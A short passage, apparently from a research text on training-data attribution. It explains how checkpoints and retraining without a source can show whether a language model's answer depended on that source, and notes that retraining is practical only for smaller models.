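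A researcher with access to the training text could check a completion's wording against it, and could use copies of the model saved during training to test whether it could answer before it was trained on the fact. Only retraining the model without the source shows whether the answer depended on it. Retraining is practical today for models of a few billion parameters, as in the experiments above, but not for the largest commercial ones.
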